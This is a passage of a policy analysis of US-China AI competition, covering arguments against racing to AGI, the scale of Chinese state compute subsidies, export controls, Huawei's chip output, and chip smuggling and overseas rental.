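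Secrecy could also come later. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission openly in 1939, before the bomb projects began. AI is already becoming less open in some ways. Chan mentioned on the Brookings podcast that Anthropic was tightening access to its models. American labs are sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from training on their models' answers, according to Chan's testimony. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to protect their products, so the travel advice is more worrying, because it came from a government and concerns the movement of researchers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had found reassuring.

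### No race, or a race nobody should run

Some of these writers claim that there is no race. Others mainly advise against racing, whether or not a race is under way. Arbel and Tokson do both, arguing that AI competition "isn't a race and isn't worth running".

Rendall and colleagues make only a tentative judgement about China. Most of their paper advises against trying to reach superintelligence first, arguing that this would be a mistake even for the likely winner because it would raise the risks of war and of losing control over AI.

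*Against racing to AGI* expresses this argument in illustrative numbers, each representing how good an outcome is for one country. It starts with the figures in brackets, which are more favourable to racing.

| The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (at first 4) | 1 (at first 2) |

Suppose that if its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and that if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Nicholson reasoned in much the same way about the railway to Seistan.

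Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the figures. They reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive lead would be hard to get and keep. A rival could steal the model, train a copy on its answers or sabotage the data centre. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because hurried development makes a catastrophe more likely. With these figures, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

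If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these figures alone, a government unsure of its rival's intentions should still race. The paper responds that the two choices are linked, because a country that holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. It takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

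The claim that there is no race and the advice not to race have different implications for how Washington should respond to Chinese subsidies. If there is no race, American alarm about the subsidies is largely a misunderstanding, which better knowledge of Chinese policy might correct. If there is a race that nobody should run, the alarm may be justified, but outspending China would be the wrong response. A Chinese crash programme to build AGI would prove Chan wrong about Beijing's aims, but most of Rendall and colleagues' argument would still hold, and their advice would become more urgent.

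## How much compute the Chinese state pays for, and who gets it

American alarm about subsidised compute is justified only if the subsidies are large and reach the companies that build the strongest models. Most direct subsidies to users of compute are small and meant for small companies, while the large sums go to data centres and chipmakers. Private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pay for most of China's AI compute themselves, and there is no public evidence that any leading lab gets its compute free.

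Announcements of public investment can make the subsidy look bigger than it is. If a city spends a billion yuan on a data centre and rents it out at full cost, it eventually gets its money back. The subsidy is only what users don't pay, such as a discount on the rent or the extra return a private owner would have demanded.

### Computing vouchers

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised AI start-ups computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. A company in Zhejiang province can get up to 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million).

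In its technical report on V3, a model from December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a typical voucher of $280,000 buys 140,000 chip-hours, or about 5 percent of V3's training. The largest Zhejiang voucher would cover about a fifth. DeepSeek's count leaves out earlier research and experiments. If those took as large a share of its compute as Epoch AI estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, the typical voucher would cover little more than 1 percent of the total compute behind V3.

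Rental prices vary widely. DataCanvas, a Chinese company that sells compute by the amount used, charges 18 yuan (about $2.70) for an hour at 312 teraflops, its chairman, Fang Lei, told the China Securities Journal (2026). That speed is the rating of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. At this price, the same voucher would buy only about 105,000 hours, and on a slower chip than DeepSeek used. Fang said many of the company's customers are students.

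Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, publicly budgets 128 million yuan a year for compute and AI, according to Lian (廉, 2026), writing in a newspaper on the website of China's statistics bureau. Of this, 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) is for computing vouchers and 20 million is for vouchers for using AI models. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing vouchers would pay for about 420 chips running all year. If 17 cities each spent as much as Hohhot on computing vouchers, the total would be about $126 million, roughly a thousandth of what Chinese companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. Some cities are much richer than Hohhot, but even ten times that total would be only about 1 percent of the companies' investment.

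Other places combine several kinds of support. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, subsidises compute and the electricity it uses, according to Zhang and Xu (张 and 徐, 2026). It has also set up a 2 billion yuan investment fund and invested just over half of it, mainly in power and computing infrastructure.

Budgets and ceilings show how much officials are prepared to spend, but companies may claim less than that. Vouchers could still matter a lot to a start-up that needs a few dozen chips to adapt an existing model, but they are too small to determine whether a company can train a model that competes with the best American ones.

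### Cheaper electricity

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips need more electricity. Unlike most vouchers, this subsidy can help the biggest companies, but it partly makes up for a cost that Beijing creates by favouring domestic chips.

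Suppose a chip costs $20,000 and uses one kilowatt around the clock, including its share of cooling. It uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. Halving that bill saves the owner about $350 a year, or $1,750 over five years, which is less than 9 percent of the chip's price.

The saving is a smaller share of a data centre's total cost. In ChinaTalk's comparison of a Chinese and an American data centre, halving the Chinese one's electricity bill would reduce its total cost over three years by 2.5 percent. Each unit of computing would then cost about 29 percent more than in the American data centre, instead of 32 percent more. On these figures, the discount offsets only about a tenth of the extra cost of using Huawei's systems.

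### State-built data centres and the national computing network

The state also builds data centres. In Zhengzhou, in central China, 60,000 domestic AI chips run at a core site of the national supercomputing network, according to *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, an article by Liu Yuanyuan (刘, 2026) in the official Science and Technology Daily. Even if each chip matched an H100, the site would have less than 4 percent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, and most Chinese chips are weaker than an H100.

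Zhengzhou is part of the national computing network, which is meant to let a company in one province use spare capacity in another. Officials want compute to become a public utility that is as easy to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). This does not mean that compute would be free, since people also pay for electricity.

So far the network works as a marketplace. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the network's platform connects more than 10,000 business users with over 200 providers, who offer more than 2,000 computing products. China's total capacity for AI computing reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year and roughly equal to the rated speed of 2.2 million H100s. The total includes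 private data centres as well as public ones, so it does not measure what the state has paid for.

A national campaign aims to bring smaller companies onto the network. He Baohong, the chief engineer of a government research academy, told the Economic Information Daily (2026) that the campaign is testing "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to make compute easier for them to use. The same article reports that the state-owned Bank of China and its partners have promised at least 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) of finance by 2030 for companies across the computing industry, including support for at least 100 large AI data centres. Borrowers must repay any loans, so the subsidy depends on how far the interest rate is below what another lender would charge.

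Earlier investment was much smaller. The network began in 2022 with a project called "East Data, West Computing", which sends computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west, where land and power are cheaper. The project had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) of direct investment by 2024, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

### The draft plan for 2 trillion yuan

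In June 2026 the Chinese government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the plan, said discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology.

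Most of the money would come from government borrowing, including special bonds that usually run for more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would add to it. The 2 trillion yuan does not include what Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies spend themselves. If the government also counted the power grid, the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan.

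Spread evenly over five years, the plan comes to 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, about 7 percent of the roughly $800 billion that the United States is investing in data centres in 2026. It would still be a large increase in Chinese public investment, which was 43.5 billion yuan over the first two years of East Data, West Computing.

By early December 2026 Beijing had not announced that it had adopted the plan. Officials have repeatedly endorsed the computing network, but have been vague about public funding for it:

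- On 18 June a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, said that market forces would play the "decisive role" in building the network, according to the government news site China.com.cn (2026).
- On 31 July the NDRC said that most of the 4 trillion yuan of new investment expected in the network by 2030 would come from companies, as Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports.
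- On 11 September the State Council, China's cabinet, "studied" work on the network and called for better use of market mechanisms. Xinhua's summary of the meeting gives no budget and mentions no approval of a funding plan.
- In October the central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation issued a national plan that again called for faster construction, the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. In November three ministries promised a national platform to monitor and allocate compute, according to Yicai.

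The 4 trillion yuan figure is also less of a commitment than it may seem. The NDRC spoke of planned investment of over 5 trillion yuan in power grids and about 5 trillion in underground pipes, but for computing, according to Liu Yuanyuan, it cited an estimate by unnamed "relevant institutions".

Bloomberg's sources expected the state to provide most of the money, while the NDRC expects companies to do so. Both could be right if the 2 trillion yuan is part of the 4 trillion, or if the NDRC counts state-owned firms such as China Mobile as companies. In either case, adding the two figures would be a mistake.

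Bloomberg did not report what labs would pay to use the new data centres. In an earlier action plan on linking computing resources, officials described their approach as "market-led, government-promoted", and the network's marketplace already sells compute. This suggests labs would pay for it, but perhaps less than the full market price, since the NDRC wants the network to be affordable.

The size of the subsidy would depend heavily on the price users pay for the compute, which nobody has published. Suppose the state spent the full 2 trillion yuan and accepted a return six percentage points below what a private owner would want. Once the data centres were running, users would receive a subsidy of 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) a year. If the state gave the compute away, the subsidy would be the entire cost of the buildings, chips and electricity. The draft plan could therefore be either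 a moderate discount or one of the largest industrial subsidies in the world.

### Funds for chips and AI companies

The state's best-documented spending is on chipmaking. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, buys shares in Chinese companies that make chips or the equipment and materials for them. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the size of its three rounds:

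| Round | Yuan | US dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 138.7 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Second (2019) | 204 billion | $29 billion |
| Third (2024) | 344 billion | $47.5 billion |

The first round supported SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC, among others. The third round was meant to increase production of AI chips and the machines that make them. Because the fund gets shares in return, it may recover its money or make a profit. It still subsidises companies by investing where private investors would not, or by waiting longer for a return. Such investment takes years to increase the supply of chips, and labs benefit only if the added supply makes compute cheaper or easier to get.

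Central and local governments also run hundreds of guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen industries and try to attract private money alongside it. Nearly a quarter of the capital these funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, according to ChinaTalk. Many of those firms do not train large models.

The Big Fund may now be moving towards investing in AI labs. In May 2026 DeepSeek was raising money at a valuation of about $44 billion and had invited the fund's third round to take part, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). DeepSeek could spend any investment from the fund on compute, but its existing owners would have to give up part of the company. This would cost more than using a voucher, though it could bring in far more money.

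### Who pays for most of China's AI compute

Rhodium Group's September 2026 survey, *Examining China's AI Financing*, gives the clearest picture of total spending. It covers the finances of 13 companies: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei; the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the labs Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. Using companies' own spending plans, Rhodium expects capital expenditure on AI infrastructure to rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It expects about $193 billion in 2027.

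Rhodium puts Chinese investment at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Its estimates for 2026 are $139 billion for China and about $800 billion for the United States, a ratio of 17 percent and a gap of about $660 billion. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that in 2025 American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. China may therefore be catching up in relative terms, although the two comparisons may not count exactly the same spending.

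The 932 billion yuan seems to include ByteDance's spending, although ByteDance is not among the 13 companies. Rhodium calls ByteDance's higher spending plan the largest contributor to this year's growth, and the total is hard to explain without it. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Even if they spent 50% more in the second half, their total for the year would be only 520 billion yuan, leaving over 400 billion for everyone else. In May ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) this year, much of it from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). ByteDance, a private company, may thus spend more this year than the draft state plan would in an average year.

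State-owned telecoms companies appear to pay for a much smaller part. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). Tencent's capital expenditure was more than three times that in the second quarter alone. CCTV reports that computing investment grew by over 80 percent at China Unicom and over 97 percent at China Telecom, but doesn't give the amounts. If all three companies spent as much as China Mobile and kept up that pace, they would account for about a tenth of Rhodium's total. They also have revenue from phone and internet customers, so much of this spending may not be subsidised.

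The estimate for 2025 is in line with other research. A team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Rhodium's growth rate implies about 460 billion.

Rhodium thinks that even more aggressive state investment would probably go to chips rather than to the leading labs. That would fit the past decade, in which the state has put far more into chipmakers than any city has put into vouchers. DeepSeek's approach to the Big Fund shows there may be exceptions.

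### What leading labs pay

The leading labs mostly rent compute or belong to companies that own it, and neither arrangement gives them free compute from the state. Rhodium describes Zhipu and MiniMax as major customers of the hyperscalers, and finds that Chinese AI companies rely heavily on share sales and bank loans to pay for their expansion. Alibaba and ByteDance, which also develop models, buy their own chips.

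The House committees' accusation that labs benefit from "subsidized compute" may still be true, since cloud providers may pass on some of what they save on electricity. A local government that owns shares in a lab might also arrange a low rent that neither publishes. The size of any such discounts is unknown and could differ greatly between labs.

Beijing could afford to do more, including giving one lab free compute, as an American-style Manhattan Project for AGI might. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $880 million, or 1.5 percent of the draft plan's average annual spending. The vouchers are modest partly because of Beijing's choice about who should get help, and partly because good chips are scarce, which money alone cannot fix.

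### Idle data centres

Public money also pays for computing capacity that nobody uses. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity was idle. An executive of Sugon, a computer maker that helps run the Zhengzhou site, told Xinhua in July 2026 that sharing work between data centres had raised use across its network from less than 50 percent to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in making the network look successful, but the starting figure it admitted to is unflattering.

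Xinhua blames the way local governments and companies built their own facilities, with different standards and no easy way to share them. This created many "computing islands", so a province could have empty data centres while a company elsewhere was looking for compute.

Fang, the chairman of DataCanvas, gave another explanation, saying that most customers other than large-model developers rarely use more than 20 percent of their AI chips' capacity for any one business purpose. High-end compute nevertheless remains scarce. Fang sells compute by the amount used, so he has a reason to emphasise the waste. His figure also describes chips that customers have already rented, which is a different problem from data centres without customers.

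A subsidy buys less useful computing when chips sit idle. If half of a data centre is unused, each hour of computing used costs about twice as much in buildings and chips as it would at full capacity. The state can fix this only if the idle chips are good enough for the work customers want to do. Linking thousands of outdated chips in distant provinces would do little for a lab that wants to train a leading model.

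The problem may have eased since 2025. According to Xinhua, China's daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level two years earlier. Newer data centres may therefore be filling up faster. But capacity is also growing fast, and local governments are still announcing targets for it. Beijing's city government, for example, wants to raise capacity from 82,000 petaflops in July to over 130,000 by the end of 2026 (Deng 2026, *China, long seen as the world’s factory*).

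### American public support

American governments subsidise compute too, mostly through tax breaks. Under a federal law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable profit in the first year instead of spreading the deduction over several years. On a $20,000 chip, at the federal tax rate of 21 percent, the company saves $4,200 at once rather than $840 a year for five years. The total is the same, but having the money earlier is worth about $450 at an interest rate of 6 percent.

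Many states also exempt large data centres from sales tax on their equipment. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the tax is 6 percent, so the exemption saves another $1,200 on the same chip. Together, the two tax breaks are worth $1,650, close to the $1,750 a Chinese data centre would save over five years if its local government halved its power bill. A 6 percent exemption costs state and local governments $6 billion for every $100 billion of equipment, far more than Chinese cities are likely to spend on vouchers.

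The United States and China also support chipmaking in similar ways. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States and a tax credit for 25 percent of a company's investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. China's Big Fund has raised about $98 billion in three rounds, but it buys shares, whereas American grants did not originally have to be repaid. In August 2025 the US government moved closer to the Chinese model by taking a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for grants it had already promised.

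The US government has also offered federal land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Private developers are supposed to pay for construction, so they mainly gain land and possibly a quicker connection to electricity.

The US government pays American labs most directly through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is many times the largest Chinese voucher, but the labs have to provide services in return. Even if OpenAI received the full amount in one year and spent it all on compute, the money would cover less than half a percent of its planned 2026 compute spending.

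## What subsidies can buy while chips are scarce

A computing voucher lets a start-up spend more on compute, but it doesn't increase the amount of compute for sale. Chinese cloud companies can expand only as fast as they get AI chips, and American export controls, Beijing's import limits and the weaknesses of Chinese factories all restrict supply. When many companies have more money to spend on the same number of chips, much of that money goes into higher prices.

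### Who keeps the subsidy

The division of a subsidy between buyers and sellers, which economists call its incidence, depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage increase in the quantity sellers offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage increase in the quantity buyers purchase when the price they pay falls by 1 percent.

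Suppose a unit of compute costs P and the state pays s towards each unit. If the user's price falls by x, the seller receives s − x more than before. Users then want more compute, by a proportion of Ed × x/P, and sellers offer more, by Es × (s − x)/P. The market settles where the two increases are equal, which gives

x = s × Es / (Es + Ed)

If the price is 100 yuan, the subsidy is 30 yuan, Es is 0.2 and Ed is 1, the user's price falls by 30 × 0.2/1.2, or 5 yuan, to 95. Sellers receive 125 yuan, so they keep 25 yuan of the subsidy. Use rises by only 5 percent. For every 100 units that users bought before, the state pays 30 yuan on each of 105 units, or 3,150 yuan in total. That is 630 yuan for each of the five extra units, compared with an original price of 100 yuan.

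These elasticities are only illustrative, and the seller who gains may not be the cloud company. If cloud companies compete for scarce chips, they pass much of the 25 yuan on to chipmakers, who may pass it on to memory makers. In September 2026 the Russian news site CNews reported that Chinese chipmakers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory became more expensive. Higher costs explain that rise, so it isn't evidence that sellers captured a subsidy. But it shows how quickly scarcity can cancel a subsidy, because after a 50 percent increase a buyer with a 30 percent discount pays 5 percent more than the original price.

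The formula applies to a subsidy that every user gets. Computing vouchers reach few companies and cover a tiny part of the market, so a start-up with a voucher can outbid other users without noticeably raising the general price. The start-up keeps nearly the whole discount, and another user goes without the chips. Vouchers can therefore help small companies, as officials intend, while adding almost nothing to the country's compute.

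Over several years the result changes, because companies can build factories. If Es rises to 2, the same 30-yuan subsidy lowers the user's price by 20 yuan and raises use by 20 percent. The state can also pay for the factories directly, as it does through the Big Fund. That helps labs only later, and only if the factories can get the machines and materials they need.

### American export controls

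In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limit on chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had a slower connection, and DeepSeek later trained R1 on it. In October 2023 the bureau redrew the limit to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips.

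Many chips still reached China legally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them reduced-performance versions. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. In April it required licences even for the H20, then relented in the summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

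The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence, but now they decide case by case. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, and the H200 scores about 15,800. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and its shipments of any given chip to China can't exceed half the number it has sold to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, so they travel from the factory in Taiwan through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

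Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but on 14 July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

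The trade lasted about three months. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why. As of early December 2026, the January rule therefore has little practical effect. On 19 November the United States also restricted the renting of chips abroad.

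### China's own limits on foreign chips

Beijing also keeps American chips out. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders. The data centres that get the most public money therefore have to buy the chips in shortest supply.

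Private companies need Beijing's permission for each import. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes American licences that allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware adds that those chips would have to go to Hong Kong, which cannot power them.

Reuters reported, via AsiaOne, that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 a chip, that many would be worth $12 billion, while Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The count may include chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sales, or it may be too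 high.

Beijing turned down compute that its companies wanted. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Import limits also make the supply of compute less responsive to price, so more of a subsidy meant for users ends up with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Officials who want those chipmakers to grow may not mind.

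### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's projected output for 2026 is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 percent.

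On that measure, the 600,000 H200 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of what Huawei will make this year, because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better of the Ascend 950's two versions and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much low-precision computing from Nvidia as from Huawei. The two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed in practice.

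Memory is the tightest bottleneck. Epoch AI built up its estimate for 2026 from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

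About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that may be too high for now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume and that Huawei has not named its supplier.

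Processors are easier for Huawei to get than memory, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* names as the bottleneck. The report conservatively estimates that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of those. Public money for SMIC alone might therefore produce processors that Huawei doesn't have the memory to turn into finished AI chips.

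Yield, the share of chips that work, limits how much SMIC gets out of each wafer. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Huawei cut the size of each processor from about 6.65 to 4 square centimetres between the 910C and the 950, probably for this reason, according to Epoch AI. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, yield would rise from 26 to 45 percent, giving 70 percent more working silicon from the same wafer. However, smaller processors each do less computing, so Huawei has to package more of them together to build a stronger chip, and each extra part adds to the risk of failure.

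SMIC also lacks the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and China can't buy them. SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. SemiAnalysis took apart a chip from SMIC's newest process and found that the repeated exposures had fitted more transistors into a given area, but had added complexity and reduced efficiency and control. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will fit into Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese factories to have Chinese-made machines comparable to ASML's until after 2030.

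Huawei's answer is to stack processors on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, promised in May that this would lead to 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, three years after TSMC's target, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked processors in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

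### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have made up much of the shortage with American chips that they smuggle in or use remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these chips probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. Grunewald also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland under the new licences.

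Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who hid the true destination from Malaysian customs would create such a gap, but differences in how the two countries classify goods might also create one.

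Renting is simpler: a company outside China buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and sells access to Chinese companies over the internet. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Grunewald gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In a 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

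The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad would equal 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is larger than Huawei's whole output for 2026. Renting abroad was therefore the main way for a Chinese company with money to get more compute quickly, and it made supply respond more to price than it would have inside China.

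American officials had been studying the practice since the summer, after a strong new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot drew attention to it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The rule that came into force on 19 November goes a long way towards closing this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

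- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
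- Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying American company.
- The government formally withdraws most of the 2025 diffusion framework.

A threshold of 760 chips allows enough compute for a small start-up but not for training a leading model. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. China's draft plan for data centres would spend about as much in an average year, though some of Nvidia's lost sales would have served customers outside China. If the forecast is right and Washington enforces the rule, China could lose access to more compute than the plan would add, because a dollar spent on Nvidia's chips buys much more compute.

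### The 80 percent target

The draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan would reserve at least 80 percent of the technology for Chinese suppliers. James (2026) warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the plan could run into the limits of domestic chip production.

A rough calculation supports this. The plan comes to about $59 billion a year. In ChinaTalk's example of a Chinese data centre, chips and servers make up 64 percent of the cost of building and equipping it. If the state spent that share of the plan on chips and servers, and bought 80 percent of them from Chinese companies, it would spend $30 billion a year on domestic hardware. At $20,000 each, this would pay for 1.5 million Ascend chips, which is Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. Some of the money would go on the rest of the servers and on networking, but even if only half went on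 chips, the plan would take half of Huawei's estimated output, which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also want to buy.

Officials could meet the target more easily by counting cables, cooling equipment and ordinary servers as technology. They could also buy from smaller chipmakers such as Cambricon, although these compete with Huawei for much of the same manufacturing capacity and memory. Or they could spend the money more slowly. If they kept to the schedule and the share, the state would probably bid up the price of Chinese chips and take some from the private companies that build the best models. Those companies could then end up with less compute, even though the plan is meant to increase the national total.

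### What cheap electricity can make up for

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 drew 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, they would use about 20 terawatt-hours a year. China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours, so this is about 0.2 percent of the total.

Abundant power lets Chinese companies tolerate less efficient hardware. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 in one rack. Cheap power also makes it worthwhile to run old chips for longer than owners elsewhere would. A data centre that gets its grid connection quickly can start operating while an American one still has no connection.

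But power can't replace chips. A lab that links two Ascends to match one H100 needs twice as many processors and more memory, both of which are in short supply. Cheap power also doesn't cancel the higher cost of Chinese hardware. In ChinaTalk's comparison, each unit of computing would still cost about 25 percent more than in the American data centre even if electricity were free.

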